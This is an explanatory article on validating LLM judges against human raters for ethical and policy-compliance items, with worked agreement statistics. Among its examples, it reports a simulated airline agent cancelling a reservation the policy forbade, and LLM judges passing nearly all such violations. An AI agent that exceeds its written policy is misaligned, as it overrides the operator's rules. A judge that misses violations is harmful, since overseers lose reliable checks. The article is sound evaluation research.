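# Human agreement as the standard for validating LLM judges on normative questions

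## LLM judges and items on which human raters disagree

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or labels the outputs of other AI systems in place of a human rater. Like a human rater's instructions, its prompt usually describes the task, the criteria and the answers to choose from. The judge reads an output, such as a chatbot's reply to a question about medication, and returns a verdict such as "harmful", a score from 1 to 5, or a choice between two replies. Researchers adopted the method because human raters are slow and cost money. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% used one and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% of that year's papers checked the judge against people.

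Researchers nearly always validate an LLM judge by measuring how well its labels match people's labels on the same items. This works well enough when a question has a known answer and the raters know it. It works less obviously for normative items, which ask what is right or permitted, because raters often disagree about those, and then it is unclear what a match with them shows.

### Two kinds of normative item

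Ethical items are normative items that ask whether something is morally wrong, harmful or acceptable, when no written rule settles the answer. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 of them from the ETHICS benchmark. Some ask whether an action is morally wrong, others whether an excuse for neglecting a duty is reasonable. In an invented example of the second format, a man has promised to cover a colleague's Saturday shift but backs out on Friday evening because he has slept badly all week. The rater must decide whether his excuse is reasonable.

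In policy-adherence items, evaluators judge whether an output complies with a given written policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes one from a simulated airline's customer service. A customer asks an AI agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy does not allow the cancellation, but the agent cancels the reservation anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The agent clearly violated the written policy, yet the LLM judge passed the conversation.

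AI developers' own rules also produce items on which human raters disagree. *SpecEval* (2025) used LLM judges to score models against the behaviour specifications that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have written for them. These specifications are worded more generally than an airline's cancellation terms, so a judge has more to interpret.

### Building a validation set

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for validating an LLM judge. Researchers sample some items, have several people label each one, reduce those labels to a single reference label per item, and compute how often the judge gives the same label.

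The third step hides disagreement. Suppose three raters label the shift item and two call the excuse unreasonable. The majority label is then "unreasonable", and it usually serves as the correct answer. A judge that answers "reasonable" is marked wrong, even though one of the three raters gave the same answer. Many studies call the majority label the gold label, but Machidon and colleagues, who also had three raters per item, are careful to describe it as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

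Researchers can also get to one answer by averaging scores or by keeping only the items on which everyone agreed. The choice can change the result a great deal. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 medical studies, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert at a rate of 0.83 but with the majority of experts at a rate of 0.51.

Validation sets also tend to be small, and researchers sometimes do the labeling themselves. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbots, checked its judge on 198 outputs, a 5% sample. Four of the five raters were authors of the paper.

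### Why so much rests on the result

Once a judge passes validation, nobody relabels the other 95% of items, so the judge's verdicts become the benchmark's scores. Guerdan and colleagues highlight two uses where this matters. In content filtering, the judge determines which outputs a system may show. In prevalence estimation, its verdicts are used to calculate the share of outputs with some property, such as the share of attacks that got a model to produce toxic text. If the judge misses toxic replies, the reported share is too low and the model looks safer than it is.

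Im's airline study shows how inaccurate a judge's score can be. Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent changed the database against policy. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on whether it also had the policy or the full transcript, and a judge built on a stronger model still passed 6. The first judge's pass rate was therefore almost no help in detecting forbidden cancellations. Repeating the test would not have helped, because the first judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time.

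Judges can also err in the other direction. In *PROBE* (2026), which audits AI agents for policy violations, two of the authors labelled 208 policy items and disagreed on one. The judge flagged 77% of the remaining 207 as violations, and its agreement with the human labels was near chance. On one policy that the authors rank as critical, none of its flags matched the human labels. Without a validation set, the flags would have looked like evidence that the agents had violated the policies.

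In *PROBE*, the judge's error is easy to identify because the human raters agreed almost perfectly with each other and the judge disagreed with them. On many normative items, human raters are divided, so a judge that departs from the majority label may be wrong or may have taken a side in their disagreement.

### Three sources of disagreement

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three reasons why raters of AI safety give different labels.

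Raters sometimes disagree because one of them has misunderstood the task or carried it out badly. On the airline item, a tired rater might notice the friendly ending and miss the cancellation. Another might label the customer's request when the task was to label the agent's response. Oesterling and colleagues describe this mix-up in safety datasets.

Raters can also disagree because a rule is unclear or context is missing. If a policy bans "offensive language" and a reply quotes some for educational purposes, the wording does not settle whether the reply breaks the rule, so two careful raters can answer differently. The shift item omits the man's job, so raters fill it in for themselves. A week of bad sleep is a serious reason to stay home if he drives an ambulance, and a weaker one if he sorts post.

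Finally, raters may hold different values. Two people can picture the same man in the same job and still disagree because one thinks a promise binds even when keeping it is unpleasant. Training does not necessarily remove such differences. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) traces disagreement between experts to different clinical philosophies, which averaging their scores cannot resolve.

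The three causes are not sharply distinct. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that tells a model to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but making it precise requires choosing between values. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) instead sorts the causes by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotator, which puts a rater's errors and preferences in the same category. Guerdan and colleagues add another cause, which is that the rating form requires raters to pick one answer even when they find both reasonable. A two-to-one split looks the same in the finished dataset whichever cause produced it.

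### Where the practice came from

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for validating LLM judges against human ratings, and neither was about ethics. In one of them, *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues gave GPT-4 a task description and a criterion such as coherence, had it write its own evaluation steps, and then had it fill in a form with a score, which for coherence ran from 1 to 5. They tested the method on news summaries that people had already rated on four qualities. The judge's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the summaries identically. This counted as a clear success because the best earlier metric in the comparison reached 0.474 and a common word-overlap metric only 0.192.

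In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also looked at a dataset in which people compared summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher scores on average, even where people had preferred the human-written ones. But those people hardly agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient on which 0 is the level expected from chance, was 0.07.

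The other paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), compared GPT-4's agreement with humans to humans' agreement with each other. Six models answered 80 questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The paper concluded that a strong LLM judge matches human preferences about as well as humans match one another, and could therefore stand in for human judges.

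For questions like those, the conclusion has some support. When voters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. Voters found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%, so some of the disagreement was not very firm. However, the researchers acknowledged that they had largely neglected safety. They expected similar methods to work for honesty and harmlessness with a modified prompt, but did not test this.

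Later studies applied both methods, correlating judge scores with human scores and comparing judge–human with human–human agreement, to normative questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which looks for undesirable dynamics in AI behaviour, had people and a judge label the same 90 items for violations of a rubric. It reports a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.71 between judge and humans and 0.76 between humans, and treats the small gap as validation. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) defends its judge of adherence to written role specifications in the same way. It adds that the judge agreed with at least one annotator on 53 of the 59 ratings where annotators disagreed. This is weak evidence, because two people who disagree give two different answers and the judge has to match only one. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) goes further and calls human agreement the "practical ceiling" for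 an automated scorer on subjective rubrics.

On ethical items, the comparison can come out as it did in 2023. Machidon and colleagues found that their raters agreed with each other at a rate of 0.881, while the three strongest models agreed with the majority label at rates of 0.883 to 0.889. But in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets, using kappa for categories and Spearman correlation for graded scores, and found some of the lowest alignment on toxicity and safety. On one large set of conversations rated for safety, GPT-4o had a kappa of −0.24 with the human labels, worse than chance. Guardrails explain part of the low alignment on such items, since models sometimes lectured instead of labelling. However, the estimated upper bound for the safety conversations, based on how well single raters matched the pooled human label,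 was only 0.27.

### What a matching percentage leaves open

Suppose, then, that two people match on 70% of items, and that the judge matches people on 70% as well. What has been shown?

Suppose two people label 100 items as acceptable or wrong, agreeing on 70 and splitting on 30, and an LLM judge's average agreement with them is also 70%. On each split item the judge matches exactly one of them, whatever it answers, so those items add 15 points to its average. The other 55 points must come from the 70 items on which the two people agreed, so the judge differs from both of them on 15 items. A judge that matched them on all 70 would have scored 85%.

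Whether those 15 verdicts are errors is a further matter. If one of them is the airline item, both people may have overlooked the cancellation and the judge may be right. If one is the shift item, the judge may have given an answer that a third of the public would give too, and two raters were too few to show it. The percentages are the same in every case. Researchers have drawn five different conclusions about what should count as validation:

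- A judge that matches people as closely as they match one another can stand in for one of them.
- Human–human agreement is not a ceiling, because single labels contain noise that a good judge can avoid, and so a judge that only equals it may be a poor one.
- Where there is a written policy, the policy is the standard, and raters' labels are only evidence of what it requires.
- Where reasonable people differ, the judge should reproduce the spread of their judgments, which no single label can represent.
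- Agreement at any level leaves open whether the judge's verdicts track wrongness or compliance at all, since a judge and its raters can share a bias or reach the same label on different grounds.

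## What accuracy, Cohen's kappa and correlation measure

Supporters of all five views cite the same few statistics, but these measure different things. A judge's scores can correlate perfectly with the raters' scores without ever equaling them. A judge can also match the raters on 90% of items and still miss every violation. In the medical studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, the median agreement rate was 0.83, the median Cohen's kappa 0.78 and the median correlation 0.69. Each median comes from a different set of 10 to 13 studies, and 0.7 on one scale can be a better result than 0.8 on another.

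### Accuracy

Accuracy is the fraction of items on which the judge gives the reference label. When researchers compare two raters and neither is the reference, they call this fraction raw agreement. Accuracy is the right figure for estimating how often the judge will match the reference label on items like those in the validation set.

Accuracy does not show how many of a judge's matches took any skill. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 model responses, 83 of which broke the rules. The last row of the table adds a "judge" that passes every response.

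| | Violations found (of 83) | False flags (of 917) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Always "no violation" | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Judge B has the higher accuracy, but both judges score below the one that never flags a violation. Violations are so rare in this set that each judge's false flags on ordinary responses outnumber the violations it correctly flags.

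Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for this reason. It is the average of sensitivity, the share of violations that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of compliant responses that it passes. A judge that gives every item the same label scores 0.50, however rare violations are. Judge A scores higher on this measure, and Collot and colleagues prefer it because it also preserves more of the difference between two models' violation rates. A team that has to investigate each flag by hand might still choose Judge B, because it may not want to weight the two error rates equally, as balanced accuracy does.

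### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to separate agreement from luck. With A for raw agreement and C for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and kappa is the fraction of that maximum the two raters achieve. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

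C is the sum, over all labels, of the share of items to which the judge gives the label times the share to which the rater gives it. The table shows three ways a judge and a rater can match on 90 of 100 replies when each labels every reply as compliant or a violation.

| | Both say compliant | Only the judge flags | Only the rater flags | Both flag | A | C | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
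| Violations common | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Violations rare | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Judge never flags | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

In the top row, the judge and the rater each use both labels half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Their actual agreement is 0.90, which is 0.40 above chance out of a possible 0.50, so kappa is 0.80. When violations are rare, both say "compliant" 90% of the time, and chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Agreement of 0.90 is then only 0.08 above chance out of a possible 0.18, so kappa falls to 0.44. In the bottom row, accuracy is still 0.90, but chance agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is 0.

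Large gaps between accuracy and kappa can have causes other than chance agreement (C). In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, the set of paired answers from the 2023 study, and found that a judge with about 85% accuracy had a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement and say that balanced labels raise it, but balanced labels lower it. With three equally common labels (A wins, B wins, tie), C is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. A kappa of 0.48 would require a C of 0.71. The likelier explanation is that their accuracy figure leaves out the items that people called ties.

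Li and colleagues make a similar mistake in their review when they cite a study with 0.80 raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of what happens when one rating dominates. At that level of agreement, kappa would be 0.60 even with two equally common labels.

### Whether the fall in kappa is a flaw

Statisticians have disagreed for decades about drops like the one from 0.80 to 0.44, mostly in medicine, where the rare label is often the disease. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) traces the argument to Feinstein and Cicchetti, who in 1990 called it a paradox that raters could agree often and still have a low kappa. They also described a second paradox, that kappa can be higher when two raters' label rates differ more. In one pair of tables, both with 60% raw agreement, kappa is 0.13 for raters who say "yes" 60% and 70% of the time, and 0.26 for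 raters who say it 60% and 30% of the time.

The best argument that kappa is flawed is that it depends on how common each label is, even when the raters' skill stays the same. Suppose two raters are each right 85% of the time, on violations and on compliant replies alike, and their errors are independent. They agree on 74.5% of items however common violations are, but their kappa is 0.49 if half the replies are violations and 0.26 if a tenth are. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots curves of this kind and finds that the fall in kappa becomes evident once one label covers more than 60% of the items.

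The statistician Kilem Gwet concluded that Cohen had the wrong formula for chance. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* gives the core of the objection, which is that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, while Cohen's version can run all the way to 1. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, keeps the shape of kappa but replaces C. For two labels, if m is the average of the two raters' rates for one of them, then:

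AC1 = (A − G) / (1 − G), where G = 2m(1 − m)

G is largest when the labels are balanced and shrinks as one label becomes more common. AC1 is therefore 0.80 in the top row of the table, like kappa, but 0.88 in the row where violations are rare. The choice between kappa and AC1 can change the result considerably. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder.

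AC1 also has a drawback, because the judge that never flags anything scores 0.89, slightly higher than the judge that finds half of the violations. In a table from Shankar and Bangdiwala, two raters each flag five of 100 items but have none in common, and kappa is −0.05 while AC1 is 0.89. Kappa is more useful here to a researcher who wants to know whether two people can recognise a violation.

Kappa should fall as violations become rarer, because it describes the labels on a particular set of items, and those labels become less informative even when the raters are equally skilled. If raters are right 85% of the time, 85% of their flags are correct when half the replies are violations. Only 39% are correct when a tenth are violations, because there are more compliant replies to flag by mistake. Balanced accuracy is 0.85 in both cases. Because kappa depends on the violation rate, it is a poor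 measure of a rater's skill, and comparing kappas across datasets with different violation rates is unsafe.

Balanced accuracy needs correct reference labels. Collot and colleagues argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known, which is reasonable for a clear-cut rule. On ethical items, though, the reference is usually the majority label, so sensitivity is the share of items most raters called wrong that the judge also calls wrong.

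Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed a simpler remedy, reporting agreement separately for each label. Agreement on violations is twice the number of items that both the judge and the rater flagged, divided by the judge's flags plus the rater's flags. Where violations are rare in the table, it is 10 / 20 = 0.50, while agreement on "compliant" is 170 / 180 = 0.94. This method doesn't require treating either set of labels as correct, and it shows which label the judge and rater agree on less. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that researchers often do not report several indices, and they recommend a different single index.

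### Policy compliance in 120 customer-service episodes

Im's study of airline and retail agents, where the forbidden cancellation came from, is a good test of these statistics because it reports all of them for the same annotators before and after they changed their criterion. The two annotators, Im and a colleague at the same company, each labelled 120 episodes. They saw the policy, the transcript and the database changes, but not any automatic evaluator's verdict. For each episode, they judged whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone.

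The two annotators agreed on task correctness 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69. They agreed on policy compliance 65% of the time, with a kappa of 0.32, even though both had the same written policy. Following a procedure fixed in advance, they met once and narrowed the compliance criterion so that an episode counted as compliant if its final state complied, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way. Both then relabelled all 120 episodes independently.

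| Policy compliance | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | Implied chance agreement (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.650 | 0.317 | 0.315 | 0.49 |
| After the meeting | 0.742 | 0.306 | 0.595 | 0.63 |

Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives the last column, C = (A − κ) / (1 − κ). Both annotators said "compliant" more often after the meeting, so chance agreement rose by 0.14, while raw agreement rose by 0.09. Agreement improved somewhat, stayed the same, or nearly doubled after the meeting, depending on the column.

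Im attributes the flat kappa to its known weakness with lopsided labels, which the published figures make it possible to check. Only one table of the 120 episodes fits all three statistics for the second round. In it, both annotators said "compliant" on 76 episodes, both said "violation" on 13, and they disagreed on 31. Two mirror-image tables fit the first round, with both annotators finding a violation on 30 episodes in one table and 48 in the other. Agreement on "compliant" therefore rose from at most 0.70 to 0.83, and agreement on "violation" fell from at least 0.59 to 0.46.

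The annotators came to agree more about which episodes were fine and less about which were not. AC1 does not show this at all. Kappa does not show it directly either, but at least it does not show a large improvement. The annotators did not necessarily become worse at recognising violations, since the narrower criterion may have removed the easy ones and left the hard ones.

The annotators settled the remaining disagreements through discussion and ended with 83 compliant episodes and 37 violations. If they did not change the labels they already agreed on, they had at first disagreed on about two thirds of the violations in the final reference.

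Im then scored four automatic evaluators against these labels, weighting the episodes to estimate performance on all 2,160 in the study. One was the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with a correct answer. The others were an LLM judge, the same judge with the policy document in its prompt, and a simple rule that checks whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change. Their accuracy on policy compliance ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, below the 0.688 that answering "compliant" every time would have scored.

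None of the four evaluators showed that they could do better than a constant answer. Without the constant answer's score for comparison, the judge's 0.67 might look respectable, since two people who had the policy reached only 0.74. On task correctness, the benchmark's own scoring does beat a constant answer, reaching 0.818 compared with 0.568 for answering "yes" every time.

A judge that scores below the baseline can still be useful. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.599 on policy compliance without the policy and 0.460 with it. With the policy, it caught all 11 of the forbidden database changes that the constant answer would pass, but it did so by marking nearly every episode as a failure, including 40 of the 55 that the annotators had found correct on all three questions. Accuracy alone does not show whether a judge misses violations or reports too many.

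### Ordered scores

Many judges give scores from 1 to 5, and plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts disagreements by their size:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed distance / average distance expected by chance)

In weighted kappa, the distance between two scores can be their difference or the square of that difference. Squaring penalises large disagreements more heavily. If every disagreement counts as 1, weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa.

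Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), but works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it is convenient when each item has a different handful of raters. It estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, while Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own label rates. For two raters and unordered labels, the two statistics coincide only when the raters' label rates are equal, and then only approximately on small sets. Norman and colleagues state the equivalence without these qualifications.

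Weighted coefficients depend on the scores having an order. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five experts and several LLM judges score an AstraZeneca research assistant on four qualities. One was whether the assistant stayed within its scope, scored as "below target", "on target" or "above target". The researchers warn that a weighted kappa is not strictly appropriate for these labels, because doing too little and doing too much are opposite failures. Policy labels such as "over-refusal", "compliant" and "violation" would raise the same problem.

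Pooling can also inflate these coefficients. The experts' agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.63 on completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 on the other three qualities, but 0.54 when all four were pooled. Granqvist and colleagues explain that differences between the qualities raise the pooled figure, because experts who all score one quality high and another low appear to agree even when they cannot tell the answers apart.

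### Correlation and strictness

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. For judge scores x and human scores y, with means x̄ and ȳ, Pearson's correlation is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Pearson's correlation reaches 1 only if the plotted pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks, so only the order of the scores matters.

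Both correlations ignore the average level of the scores. Suppose raters give four replies scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The judge's scores are all one point lower but are spaced the same way around their mean, so both correlations are 1. Exact agreement is 0 because no scores match, and plain kappa is −0.23. Weighted kappa is 0.33 if disagreements are weighted by distance and 0.71 if they are weighted by squared distance.

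*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) reports a similar case. Sixteen managers and an LLM judge scored AI-written business decisions from 1 to 5. The judge averaged 3.53 and the managers 4.58. The Spearman correlation between their scores was 0.715, yet the judge came within one point of the managers' mean on only 57.5% of the ratings. The quality closest to policy adherence was whether the decision respected the stated constraints. On that quality, the correlation was 0.898, but the judge averaged 3.20 and the managers 4.66.

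Ozturk Birim and colleagues defend their choice of correlation by arguing that agreement coefficients assume interchangeable raters who use the scale in the same way, and that a machine and a panel of managers are not such raters. This is a fair defence for a study that compares decisions made under different conditions, because a judge that scores every decision lower by the same amount leaves the differences between conditions unchanged. The lower scores would matter if a company blocked every output that scored below 4, because the managers would pass most of these decisions and the judge would block many of them.

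Granqvist and colleagues investigated the cause of this strictness. Their chosen judge disagreed with the majority of experts on completeness in seven cases, and was one step harsher each time. In four of these cases, it withheld full marks because a table was missing a column. In two of those four, an expert had noted the same missing column and still called the answer complete. The experts had considered whether the answer was good enough to use, while the judge followed the wording of the criteria.

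With binary labels, correlation and kappa are nearly the same statistic. Let p be the share of items that the judge flags, q the share that the rater flags, and b the share that both flag. Some algebra gives:

κ = 2(b − pq) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

r = (b − pq) / √[p(1 − q) × q(1 − p)]

Kappa and correlation have the same numerator, b − pq, which is how far the rate of joint flags exceeds the rate expected by chance. Kappa divides it by the arithmetic mean of p(1 − q) and q(1 − p), and correlation divides it by their geometric mean. If the judge and rater flag equally often, so that p = q, the two means are equal and κ = r. If one flags more often than the other, the geometric mean is smaller, so correlation is further from zero than kappa unless both are zero.

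If a rater flags 10 replies out of 100 and a judge flags the same 10 and 20 more, their correlation is 0.51 and their kappa is 0.41. For binary labels, researchers also call this correlation the Matthews correlation coefficient. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a study of errors by models that interpret remote-sensing images, reports it with accuracy and kappa. Reporting the two flag rates, 10% and 30%, would show the difference in strictness more clearly than a second coefficient does.

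### Correlation over averages

Some validation studies average the scores for each model and then correlate the averages. The result is usually higher than the correlation over single replies, because averaging cancels errors in different directions.

Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 across models, and the human score and the judge's score for a single reply each add independent noise with a variance of 4. The expected correlation between the two scores over single replies is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20. Averaging 20 replies per model divides the noise variance by 20 and raises the correlation to 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83, even though the judge is no better at telling a good reply from a bad one.

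Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and a panel of three LLM judges rate the behaviour of 25 models, including how cautious and how deferential they were. People agreed only modestly about single replies, with coefficients between 0.18 and 0.43. Human and judge ratings correlated at 0.51 when averaged by model. That supports a rough ranking of models by caution, but it is weak evidence that the panel can be trusted to rate any single reply. The correlation is also based on only 25 models, and for the behaviour that Contreras calls responsiveness, the correlation of 0.59 had a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.86.

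Averaging over raters has a similar effect. In the study of business decisions, one manager's scores correlated with another's at only 0.158 on average, while the judge's scores correlated at 0.715 with the mean of all 16 managers. The two correlations are not directly comparable, because the mean is a much steadier target than any one manager's scores.

Averaging scores over many replies does not remove errors that are all in the same direction. If a judge gives one model higher scores because of its style, that model's average will still be too high after a thousand replies. Averaging can also lower the correlation when the models hardly differ, because it removes the differences between replies and leaves little variation to correlate.

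### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Researchers often describe kappa values with a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, a kappa above 0.80 is "almost perfect", one above 0.60 is "substantial", one above 0.40 is "moderate" and one above 0.20 is "fair". Lower positive values are "slight", and negative ones are "poor". The statistician Douglas Altman later kept the cut-offs but changed some of the labels, with "very good" and "good" at the top and "poor" for values up to 0.20. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, which prints both scales, points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. The labels don't take that use into account, which is one of several reasons they make poor thresholds.

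The label for a judge's kappa can change with the dataset. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.47 ("moderate") on MT-Bench, 0.28 ("fair") on a set of questions with objectively correct answers and 0.77 ("substantial") on a third set. A change in the violation rate alone can also change the label. The two raters who are right 85% of the time drop from "moderate" to "fair" when violations become rare.

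A small difference in kappa can also move a judge from one agreement category to another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) identified judges whose kappa was close to the human average of 0.801 and classed them all as human-like. Their scores ranged from 0.781 to 0.816, which spans the "substantial" and "almost perfect" categories.

A label such as "substantial" agreement can cover very uneven performance across criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Its criteria included whether a reply validated a delusion and whether it failed to refer the person to help. Two judges had overall kappas of 0.75 and 0.68, rated "substantial", and the third had 0.56, rated "moderate". On individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, and a developer would need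 to know which criterion had the 0.34. The researchers chose kappa because they expected mostly negative labels and considered it robust to imbalance, but kappas are hardest to compare with one another when labels are imbalanced.

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to apply the scale to AC1, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. After the meeting in Im's study, the annotators' kappa would count as "fair" on the scale and their AC1 as "moderate", almost "substantial", for the same 120 pairs of labels.

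### Choosing a statistic

For binary verdicts, such as whether an agent broke a policy, the four counts in the two-by-two table are more useful than any coefficient and fit on one line. They give sensitivity and specificity if the reference is trustworthy. Agreement on each label, with kappa as a summary, is better when the reference is only another person's opinion. Readers also need a baseline for accuracy, which is the accuracy of a judge that gives every item the most common label. Kappa is always 0 for such a judge, but an accuracy of 0.67 is hard to interpret without knowing that the baseline is 0.69.

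Weighted kappa is suitable for ordered scores that people will read as scores or compare with a cut-off. Reporting the judge's and the raters' average scores alongside it shows whether the judge is harsher than the raters. A constant answer is again a useful baseline. A judge that gave every business decision a 5 would have missed the managers' mean by 0.42 points on average. The actual judge was more than a point too low on average, but unlike the constant judge's, its scores distinguished better decisions from worse ones.

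Spearman's correlation is the natural statistic for rankings. It is calculated over the items being ranked, which are models for a leaderboard and single replies when the judge has to pick the best of several. Giving every item the same score produces no ranking, so the baseline has to be a crude feature that can rank the items, such as word count. In Contreras's results, when averaged by model, human ratings of how much the models padded their answers correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings and at 0.44 with word count.

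## The view that agreeing as well as a human is enough

Before researchers had LLM judges, they asked people whether outputs were harmful or broke a policy. They hired a few raters from a larger pool and used their labels, without expecting any two raters to agree on every item. The case for parity with humans starts from this practice. If nobody can tell a judge's labels from those of another rater in the pool, the judge's labels can support any conclusion that the human labels could. Anyone who rejects the judge's labels must then also reject the human labels and the earlier studies that relied on them.

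The argument is most persuasive on ethical items, which have no answer key. A proof can show that the judge and all the raters are wrong about a maths problem, but no comparable check exists for whether a man was wrong to back out of a Saturday shift. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) argue that on tasks without a ground truth, human judgment defines the correct label. On that view, a judge that does as well as the people who define the answer needs no further validation.

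Parity also gives researchers a reference point. An accuracy of 0.70 against the majority label is hard to interpret by itself, because a single human rater would also score below 1, by an amount that varies by task. Comparing the judge with a human rater on the same items accounts for the task's difficulty.

Another argument for this view is cost. The *EUDAIMONIA* benchmark, for example, has 3,147 checks and covers 26 models, which makes about 82,000 verdicts. Research groups are unlikely to pay people for that many, or to pay them again whenever a company releases a model. A judge slightly less accurate than a person could still estimate a violation rate better if it labels a thousand times as many items and its errors are random.

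The argument assumes that the human labels were good enough for the purpose and that the judge resembles another rater. Researchers have developed increasingly formal tests of the second assumption.

### Two figures side by side

The most common way to show parity is to compare judge–human agreement with human–human agreement. *EUDAIMONIA*, for example, reports kappas of 0.71 and 0.76 respectively. Six members of the research group worked in three pairs, each labelling 30 of the 90 items, so the human figure comes from only 90 pairs of labels. Its standard error is about 0.07 by the usual approximation, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.62 and 0.90. The data are therefore consistent with a judge that equals the raters or one that is a good deal worse.

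The researchers ran a second study on 180 new items, 20 for each of nine requirements, and found a wider gap, with a kappa of 0.65 between judge and human and 0.73 between two humans. The judge agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other on whether a reply expressed emotions (92.5% against 85%), but less often on whether it flattered the user (70% against 90%). Twenty items per requirement is a very small sample, but judges from two other companies did even worse on flattery, at 65% each. By the main judge's verdicts, flattery is also among the three requirements that models violate most often. A pooled kappa near the human one is therefore weak evidence that this particular result is accurate.

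*Judge's Verdict* replaces the informal comparison with a rule. Three experts and 54 LLM judges scored 1,994 answers to factual questions against reference answers. Judges whose scores correlated at 0.80 or more with the experts' average went on to a human-likeness test:

z = (κ − μ) / σ

Here κ is the judge's average kappa with the experts, μ is the average kappa between two experts, and σ is the standard deviation of the experts' kappas. A judge counts as human-like if z is between −1 and 1, as it was for 23 judges. Another four scored above 1, which the paper calls "super-consistent", and it leaves open whether they are more reliable than people or oversimplify the task.

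Three experts form only three pairs, so σ comes from three numbers. The published z-scores imply that it was about 0.02, which makes the human-like range narrow. (They also imply a human average near 0.78, although the paper gives 0.801. Measured from 0.801, some of the judges it classes as human-like, such as Claude Sonnet 4 with a kappa of 0.768, would fall below the range.)

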